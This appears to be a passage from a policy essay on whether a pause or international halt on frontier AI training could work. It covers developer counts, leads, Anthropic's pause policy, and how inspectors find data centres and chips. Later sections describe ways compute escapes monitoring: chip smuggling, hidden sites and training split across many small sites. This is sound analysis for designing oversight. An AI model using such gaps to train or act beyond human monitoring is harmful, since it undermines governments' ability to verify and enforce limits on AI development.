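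The estimated date also moved. Barak said Israeli leaders had at first expected the zone to begin late in 2012, but his CNN interview implied a start around the summer of that year. By November 2012, he put the critical point in the spring or early summer of 2013 (The Jewish Press, 2012). Better information may explain some of these changes, but outsiders had no published failure value to check them against.

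Barak's first version of the claim was also too broad. He said that "no one" would be able to act, but the United States had heavier bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, and could have attacked long after Israel lost the ability. By the following year he was describing a point beyond which Israel might not be capable of a "surgical operation". Zenko quotes this phrase in *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?* and calls even this zone "ill-defined". Herzog reports that many American officials thought the concept too narrow because it considered only one part of Iran's programme and one way of countering it.

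Barak had a reasonable answer to the point about American bombers. He told Obama that there were "no future contracts in statesmanship", and that no president could commit himself to what he would do a year or two later. The option would still exist, but Israel would no longer control it. Similarly, a government that relies on another country to halt a dangerous AI training run has a fallback only as long as that country is willing to act.

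Israelis disagreed about whether they had the option. Barak had begun preparing a strike capability in 2009 and believed it was ready by mid-2010. That November the military chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, said the preparations had not yet "crossed the threshold of operational capability". Barak thought Ashkenazi was wrong. Several ministers opposed a strike for other reasons, including the danger that it would drive Iran to build a bomb sooner.

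The warning was also a way to pressure Washington. *Restraining an Ally* argues that Israel deliberately led the Americans to believe an attack could be imminent, to obtain harsher sanctions and a firmer military commitment. The head of Israel's intelligence service received orders in 2011 to be ready for a strike within 15 days, and later said he had doubted all along whether the leaders meant it. Barak may have believed his estimate, but he was the main source of the warning and stood to gain if the Americans believed it, so the claim fails the fifth test.

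Israel did not attack in 2011 or 2012. Barak later said that plans to strike had fallen through three times between 2010 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). Sanctions tightened, the United States and Iran opened a direct channel in Oman in 2013, and the two countries and others reached a nuclear agreement in 2015. The agreement ended uranium enrichment at Fordow, according to LobeLog's *The Attack on Iran that Wasn’t*. This temporarily reversed one of the changes that had made the zone seem permanent. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and American bombers struck Fordow during the same conflict.

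Barak may have been right about Israel's own abilities in 2012, but losing one option by a certain date did not mean losing every option, and someone who had heard only the deadline could easily have confused the two.

### When nobody knows the failure value

Flood planners know how high a wall is, and nuclear inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but people watching AI mostly lack comparable thresholds. Nobody knows how little compute would be enough to train a dangerous model, or how short a developer's lead can become before it is too short to use. Legal thresholds such as the European one do not provide this information, because a model can cross them without making any fallback infeasible.

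The failure value for AI may also move, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was fifty years ago. Monitoring could also change what is being measured, which is not a problem with tide gauges. Companies or governments could move chips or withhold results once they knew what inspectors were counting, just as Iran could disperse and bury its facilities in response to the threat of attack.

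Some of London's failure values, however, are partly matters of choice, such as protecting the city against a flood with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance, or treating 50 closures a year as the most the barrier's operators should accept. Officials chose a standard, and engineers worked out what it required. A government that names the smallest cluster it will search for makes the same kind of choice, but it still has to estimate what people could do with a smaller one.

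If the failure value is uncertain, an analyst can calculate closure time for a range of values. In the developers' pause example, suppose the pause might stop working at any catch-up cost between $50 million and $400 million. If the cost is now $800 million and halves each year, closure time is between one and four years. The developers need two years' notice, so they cannot tell whether they are late. If the cost fell by two-thirds each year, closure time would be between about eight months and two and a half years. A faster decline narrows the range, but it also leaves less time to act.

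Developers can keep monitoring if the closure time is longer than the required notice for every plausible failure value. If it is shorter for every value, they should already have begun preparing. If it is longer for some values and shorter for others, they can't decide by calculating more precisely, and have to weigh the consequences of preparing too early against those of preparing too late.

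## How many developers are at the frontier, and how large is the leader's lead?

A pause among developers has to include everyone who could catch up with the leader before it ends, so arranging one requires counting those developers. In 2026 the count ranges from two to at least nine, depending on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still be included.

### Models above a fixed line and models near a moving one

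Published forecasts mostly count models rather than developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median estimate that 165 models will have passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from 23 at the end of 2024. Their 90 per cent interval is 103 to 306. They also forecast the number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, and their median stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

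Both figures come from one simulation. Kumar and Manning assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold each year, a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the historical rate (6.3). In 2025 and 2026, they assign 40 per cent of this compute to training models that are released, and 30 per cent after that. They assume the largest model takes between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. They divide the total among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. Under this division, models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90 per cent. The simulation then draws models of each size until the compute runs out.

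The number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises partly because it is cumulative. A model released in 2024 still counts in 2028, whereas the other figure covers a single year's releases. Training compute also keeps growing while the threshold stays fixed. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is an ordinary amount a few years later.

The count near the largest model stays level because the growth in budgets cancels out. Call the year's total training compute T and the largest model's share s, so that the largest model uses sT. Models within a factor of ten of it use about 0.9T between them. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average about 0.39sT each, so their number is:

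0.9T / 0.39sT ≈ 2.3 / s

The count does not depend on T. The middle value of s in the forecast is about 16 per cent, which gives 14 or 15 models, in line with the published median. A share of 50 per cent would give about five models, and a share of 5 per cent about 46. The forecast count is therefore stable largely because Kumar and Manning use the same range of shares for every year. If one developer pulled far ahead, s would rise and the count would fall.

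They checked the method by applying it to 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every observed count, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) separately projects a similar pattern, with more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 but only about 11 a year within a factor of ten of the largest. The annual figure is 3 and 56 in its more extreme scenarios.

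A regulator can use the cumulative count to plan its workload. The count is little help in judging whether a pause is feasible, because it could rise tenfold while the same five companies trained every model.

### Developers within reach of the leader

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a more direct count. The table uses Epoch AI's data to show each developer's best score among models released by mid-June 2026. It converts the gaps in score to time at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

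| Developer | Best ECI score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | less than 1 |
| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

Two developers were within three points of the top, four within seven and at least nine within fourteen. Six points is a substantial gap. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a five-point gain at the index's launch corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. But the scores are uncertain. The range for Google's best model, 152.5 to 163.0, overlaps the range for OpenAI's, so a count that depends on a point or two is unreliable.

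Other tests give similar results for the leading developers but different results for those behind them. In July the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three. By September the firm had revised its tests, and the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was three points. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place with 53 points, and Meta came third with 48.

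The highest ECI score reached 174 in November, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a set of charts based partly on Epoch AI's data. A developer would now need a score of about 167 to be within six months of the leader at the old rate. A developer that has released nothing stronger since June is at least eleven months behind. These comparisons could be off by a few points because the scores shift over time.

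The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows a much tighter cluster. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 four developers were within 22 points of each other: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). A year earlier the top four had spanned about 97 points. If Arena scores work like chess ratings, a model 97 points ahead of its rival would win about 64 per cent of votes against it, and a model 22 points ahead would win about 53 per cent.

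Stanford HAI's top tier has six developers, the lowest of which is DeepSeek, 79 points behind the leader. The same chapter gives scores for models from ByteDance (1,464) and Z.ai (1,454) that would put both companies ahead of Alibaba, one of the six. At least eight developers were therefore within 79 points of the leader.

xAI came second on Arena in March and last of the nine developers on the ECI in June. Voters may reward a pleasant answer that does little for a benchmark score, and developers can also tailor their models to the voters. Singh and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis Stanford HAI cites, found that training on more Arena-style data improved results on tests derived from Arena. They also argued that developers who can try out several variants in private have an advantage. For a pause, what matters is which developers could soon build a dangerous model, and the ECI is probably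 a better guide to that than a popularity vote.

### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with the median leader holding the top score for about seven weeks.

Those figures are for models, so they include cases where a developer overtook its own earlier model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1 follows OpenAI's o1-mini. Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one developer to another.

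At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress amounts to slightly less than two points. That is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score, so some of the changes may not have been real. Even so, the record gives little reason to think any developer since GPT-4 has had a long lead to use up.

### Compute is concentrating in fewer hands

A simple count gives a small developer the same weight as a large one. Economists often correct for this with an effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

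effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five developers of equal size give an effective number of five. If one of them accounted for nearly all of the total, the effective number would be close to one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These are about 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent of their combined total, so the effective number of developers is 4.5.

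The figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and at the top of that range the effective number would be 4.1. Leaving out Chinese developers affects the result more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the estimates began with American companies because Epoch's researchers know them best. Adding five hypothetical Chinese developers with 200,000 H100e each would raise the effective number to about six.

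The effective number of developers will probably fall among the American companies. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to take a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If both companies kept quadrupling their compute each year while the other three tripled theirs, there would still be five developers after two years, but the effective number would be 3.9.

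Rental agreements can have the same effect much sooner. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures lowers the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2, although SpaceXAI is also building more capacity. By November, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If that continues, compute will become concentrated in two companies of similar size.

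Arena scores could converge while compute was concentrating partly because developers use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models for its users. Those chips do not train the next model, though the income from them helps pay for it. A developer can therefore be far behind in total compute but much less far behind in research. Followers can also spend less to reach a known capability than the company that reached it first. And when several models approach full marks on a test, the test can no longer separate them.

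Frontier developers may no longer be converging. Arena showed a narrow spread in March, but OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead of all other developers on the ECI in June and Artificial Analysis in September. These are the two companies that Epoch AI expected to gain compute. The change could reflect differences between the tests rather than a real shift, but the March figures are worth rechecking.

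### Does each extra developer make a pause harder?

A pause is harder to agree on and to verify when more developers are at the frontier. If each developer agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is 73 per cent with three developers (0.9³) and 43 per cent with eight (0.9⁸). If the developers inspect one another, three developers have three pairs to cover and eight have 28, unless they all accept the same auditor.

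How many have to agree depends on how long the pause is meant to last. Suppose those who join stand still while everyone else improves by 14 points a year. A three-month pause then needs only the developers within 3.5 points of the leader, but a year's pause needs everyone within 14. Applied to the June scores, this gives:

| Length of pause | Gap an outsider could close | Developers who must join | Chance that all agree |
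|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 2 | 81% |
| 6 months | 7 points | 4 | 66% |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 7 | 48% |
| 12 months | 14 points | 9 | 39% |

This also means the indicator fails at seven developers if the organisers want at least an even chance of unanimous agreement. In June, a limit of six developers would have allowed a pause of about eight months.

The assumption that developers decide independently is the weak point. They read the same research and watch the same incidents, so whatever persuades one may persuade the rest. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence of danger is clear enough to convince everyone, and that otherwise each developer is as likely to refuse as to agree. Each developer still agrees 90 per cent of the time, but a group of three now agrees unanimously 82.5 per cent of the time and a group of eight 80 per cent, so the number of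 developers hardly matters.

The four biggest developers quickly endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, which gives this some support, though endorsing a call is much easier than stopping work.

Some developers' decisions to stop can also make others less likely to stop. Once seven have stopped, the eighth stands to gain the lead and many of their customers by continuing. If this incentive cut its probability of agreeing from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of a complete agreement would fall from 43 to 24 per cent. An additional developer therefore reduces the chance of agreement most when it doubts the danger or badly needs to catch up, and neither condition can be identified just by counting developers.

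Of the nine developers in the June table, five are American and four are Chinese. If Washington and Beijing could each bind every developer in their own territory, a pause would need two decisions instead of nine. If each government were 90 per cent likely to agree, both would agree 81 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent each, both would agree only 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the odds for eight independent developers. To beat those odds, each government would have to be more than about 66 per cent likely to agree. The two governments also would not cover every developer for long. Mistral, a French company, was only eight points behind DeepSeek on Arena in March.

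### How many months does the leader have?

The size of the leader's lead is a separate signal from the number of developers, because a leader that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead. One developer could be a year ahead of eight others, for example, or the only two developers at the frontier could be level.

In June OpenAI was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic, which is about a week of progress at the usual pace and well within the margin of error. Neither had enough of a lead to slow down alone without falling behind the other, but both were about five months ahead of Google.

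Release dates distort such figures. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 with a score of 155.1, less than a point below a model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. By June the gap to the leader was 6.2 points, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic had released new flagship models and Google had not. Google may have had a stronger model in development all along. An outsider who measures leads from public releases could mistake a difference in release timing for a difference in ability, and a developer relying on that measure might pause for five months when its rival needed only one to catch up.

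The lead in months also depends on how fast the rivals are progressing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR judged, according to Globaia's summary, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. It attributed most of the increase to AI systems that help with the research.

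How long a lead lasts after the leader stops depends on how fast its rivals improve. If they improve by 14 points a year, a seven-point lead lasts six months. If they have doubled their pace as well, it lasts three months. METR studied only Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether rivals have sped up too.

### A promise to pause that depends on being ahead

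Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

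One argument for the condition is that a company that stops while level with its rivals gives up its influence over what happens next, and those rivals may be less careful. But companies also have the most reason to cut corners in a close race, which is when the condition does not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic had no lead on the June scores.

The condition also depends on the gap between developers, which is hard to measure. Anthropic knows what its own unreleased models can do but has to guess about everyone else's, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that the race is close. Outsiders see only released models, so they would struggle to show that the company was wrong unless the gap was much larger than the usual seven weeks at the top. Anthropic has still slowed down to some extent under the policy, by delaying its next flagship model.

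If every leading developer adopted the same rule, none would pause while they were level, and each would have a reason to race for the lead that would let it pause. A promise to pause if the nearest rival does the same would avoid this. In June, such a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic could have allowed a pause of about five months, provided Google was no further along than it appeared from its public models.

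## How much of the world's AI compute could be found and monitored?

Two companies that agree to pause can let each other inspect their data centres, but an international halt also has to cover chips whose owners have not agreed to it. Governments therefore need to know how many chips inspectors could reach and how many they would miss.

Four quantities are easy to confuse here.

| Quantity | Latest figure |
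|---|---|
| Compute owned by five large companies | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Compute at sites in Epoch AI's public database | 46% in December 2026 |
| Compute that inspectors could monitor | No standard estimate, but at least 71% if every host country cooperated |
| Compute that an independent authority monitors | Probably close to zero |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024. It bases this mainly on chip makers' revenue, company statements and analysts' estimates of each company's purchases. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they use. Inspectors who wanted to see the chips Anthropic uses, for example, would mostly have to visit buildings that house Amazon's and Google's chips.

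A company can own chips at sites that outsiders have never identified. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its database of 86 sites covered 44 per cent of world compute. By 3 December, Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total precisely.

The share of the world's AI compute that inspectors could monitor depends on which governments admit them. The five large owners are all American companies that know where their chips are, and the US government could order them to disclose the locations. If the countries hosting the chips also admitted inspectors, at least 71 per cent of the compute could be monitored. Without that cooperation, the figure could be much lower.

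In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cloud companies keep detailed records of chip use for billing and fraud detection. These could help inspectors, though each company's records cover only its own customers.

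### How to find a data centre and estimate its size

Epoch AI's researchers start their search for data centres with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

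Cooling units can also be used to estimate a data centre's size, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

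Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the researchers divide by a factor that accounts for this to get the power available to computing equipment. They then estimate how many chips that power could run. For most chips not made by Nvidia, they multiply the chip's power rating by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts, and a site with 100 MW available to computing equipment could run about 57,000 of them.

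Analysts also have to know which chips are inside, and they usually infer this from what the owner was buying at the time. Misidentifying the chips can cause a larger error than miscounting cooling fans. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt of computing power, while a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 480. An analyst who knew only a building's power could be wrong about its compute by a factor of two and a half.

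Analysts can check the images against permits. In the United States, data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and power. Permits cover what the owner intends to build, so they can differ from images of what has been built so far. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW.

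Equipment specifications alone would allow errors of a factor of two in either direction, but where the researchers had a reference value, the cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. They expect 80 per cent of their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They have also made larger mistakes, as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

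Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how much computing power is spreading, because they do not show the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that the images cannot show chips, but finds them useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. It found that sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates did not always match what their owners had announced.

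Heim and Pilz's objection matters less if inspectors can go inside. Under a treaty that allows visits, a satellite only has to locate the building, because inspectors can count the chips. If a country refuses visits, others have only the rough estimate to go on.

The Federation's study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city blocks with no obvious signs from above. Epoch AI also warns that sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. Sites just under that limit are still large, since a 100 MW site with recent chips can hold around 100,000 H100e.

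Even so, the 46 per cent figure reflects a modest private effort, and a determined government could probably find more. Epoch AI's staff use mostly public evidence, concentrate on the United States and generally leave out sites that opened before 2024. Governments can demand sales records and electricity bills, and they have intelligence services.

### One per cent of a very large number

Suppose inspectors did extremely well and reached 99 per cent of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, so the remaining 1 per cent would be 200,000. At 40 per cent of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the missing chips would deliver in 90 days:

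200,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if inspectors had covered 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, the remaining 1 per cent could have repeated that run in under three months. It could have passed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

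The stock has grown a great deal since then. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year. Epoch AI finds that sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, manufacturers would sell another 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* separately reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives a total of 52 million if it applies to the whole stock. Both totals are extrapolations, but 50 million is a reasonable working figure for the end of 2026. One per cent of that is 500,000 H100e, which could deliver 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

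Inspectors can find a larger percentage of chips and still miss more of them. If they miss 10 per cent of 20 million chips one year and 5 per cent of 50 million the next, they halve their failure rate but miss 2.5 million chips instead of 2 million. When the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the missed share has to fall by more than 60 per cent a year to keep the number of missing chips constant.

The amount of AI compute owned outside the five companies grew in 2025, even though their share had risen to 71 per cent by the end of the year. At that point, everyone else owned about 5.8 million H100e. A year earlier, they would have owned only about 2.5 million, even if the five companies' share had still been as low as 63 per cent.

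For a halt, the better indicator is the unmonitored residual (the number of chips outside inspectors' reach), because analysts can compare it directly with the number needed for a forbidden training run. The table assumes each H100e runs at the speed used above.

| Training run to prevent | H100e needed to finish in 90 days | H100e needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling | 320 | 80 |
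| 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold | 3,200 | 790 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published estimate as of September 2025 | 161,000 | 40,000 |

Which of these possible failure values is right depends on how large a training run a government needs to prevent. The right value falls as training methods improve. It also falls as a halt gets longer, because a secret project needs half as many chips to finish the same run in two years as in one.

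The total number of unmonitored chips may exaggerate the danger, because most of them belong to businesses and universities that have no interest in secret training, and chips spread across a thousand buildings cannot easily work on one model. That is a reason to estimate both the total and the largest group of chips that a single hidden project could assemble. The percentage of compute that is monitored gives neither number.

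The percentage is still useful for planning inspections, and part of its trend is good news. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while worldwide sales of new capacity double about every nine months. Inspectors could cover roughly a tenth of the estimated world stock by visiting the five largest sites in the database, which together hold about 4.9 million H100e.

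Satellite surveys can also miss chips that have not been installed yet. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thinks between 12 and 16 million were running. The other 4 to 8 million were probably on their way to data centres or waiting for installation. A count of working sites would miss these chips, so inspectors also need sales records, which would reveal them.

### Smuggled chips

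The best-studied part of the residual is American chips smuggled into China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

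The researchers estimated the number in two ways. They first added up cases in indictments and news reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. They then multiplied the estimated number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000. They averaged the results of the two simulations to get the combined figure.

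The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. The researchers put it at 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25. For the same set of known cases, the lowest rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest. The methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, although some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

Half of the alleged diversion in the case list involves one company's servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro on charges that he masterminded a $2.5 billion scheme to send its products to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that he has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI counts the case as about 141,000 H100e but allows that only half of the servers may have reached China.

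Another large entry comes from a stocktaking discrepancy like those nuclear inspectors look for. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's own inventory found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's simulation includes the possibility that none of those processors went to China.

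Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not rely on prosecutors or journalists. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In September 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the mix of chip models was the same as in the Supermicro case, that would be about 180,000 H100e. Customs figures can also disagree for other reasons, such as differences in how countries classify goods, so the gap supports the larger estimate but does not prove it.

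Smuggling also shows how percentages can hide growth. Epoch AI's median estimates are that smugglers moved about 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The running total therefore quadrupled in a year, but its share of the world's stock rose only from about 2.4 to 3.3 per cent.

It is unclear whether chip smuggling has continued to grow. The US government has loosened some export controls, at least on paper, and prosecutors have broken up several large smuggling operations. Both should reduce smuggling, but demand for chips in China remains strong.

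### Chips in China and at military sites

At the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100e of chips that it had made itself or imported legally, and about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, generally legally, but inspectors in the host country could reach those chips.

Outsiders can identify few of the Chinese sites. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September were in China. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a map based on the database, attributes this to the limits of open sources and says the count doesn't show where companies are building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei has 81,000 H100e at Horinger, one of the better-known sites, and will have 141,000 there in early 2028. Colossus 2 is about eighteen times as large as Horinger is now. But if Huawei's chips were as efficient in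 use as the calculation above assumes, six months of computing at Horinger could match the largest training run in Epoch AI's September 2025 estimates.

China's own production will probably add to unmonitored compute more slowly than imports could, because Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

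There is much less evidence about military sites. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for restricted chips and counted only those named explicitly. It says its findings almost certainly understate how many chips smugglers have diverted. There is no reliable public count of the AI chips held by any major military. Armed forces don't announce their data centres or post the permits online, so the methods that found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi would work poorly. Governments would also be least willing to open these sites to foreign inspectors.

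The size of the residual therefore depends heavily on who joins an agreement. The table uses end-of-2025 figures and assumes that all the missing chips are being used together, as nuclear inspectors assume about missing material.

| If inspectors could not reach | H100e missed | Training possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Any chips in China | 1.9 million | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
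| Any chips except those of the five large American owners | 5.8 million | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |

All three figures are far above any failure value in the earlier table. If they are right, a halt without China would not have prevented a rival from training a frontier model. If China cooperated, the smuggled chips would be less of a problem because Chinese officials could look for them there. That would still leave chips that both governments had lost track of or that one was hiding from the other, and no public estimate covers those.

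### Chips that report where they are

Governments could keep better track of exported chips if the chips could prove their location. In the most common proposal, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip is not in the country where its owner claims to have installed it, but it could not reveal which building the chip was in or what it was computing.

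Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification on advanced chips that American companies export. In April 2026 Ansari found that export controls still provided no way to verify who was using a chip after its sale or detect its diversion through another country. Location checks would be least effective for chips that smugglers have already moved.

A halt requires evidence about what chips are doing as well as where they are. Ansari rates twenty possible mechanisms for gathering this evidence by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has been 95 per cent accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to hide their training. Electricity meters can show that a building is using a lot of power, but not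 whether the power is going to AI training or to other computing, such as weather forecasting.

The most useful mechanism for a treaty would be a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that records how many operations it has performed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for finding faults, but they were not designed to stop an owner from changing them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. A government that needed such counters for a halt would have to start the work five and a half to eight years ahead, and the stock of chips without them would keep growing during that time.

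### Training spread over many sites

Inspectors could also miss a large training run if developers divided it among many sites that each looked too small to matter.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation uses several of its own data centres. Google did this for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Distributed training causes inspectors little trouble as long as each data centre is large enough to find, because they can add up the compute across the company's sites.

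Decentralised training uses chips that many people or companies contribute over the internet, without a central coordinator. It would be harder to detect and also harder to stop, because there might be no company that could be ordered to stop and no single building to switch off. No project was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, though some aimed to be.

The main obstacle to training a model across separate sites is communication. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is fast over specialised cables inside a building but slow over the internet. Newer methods reduce how much they exchange, often by a factor of several hundred, but may lower the model's quality.

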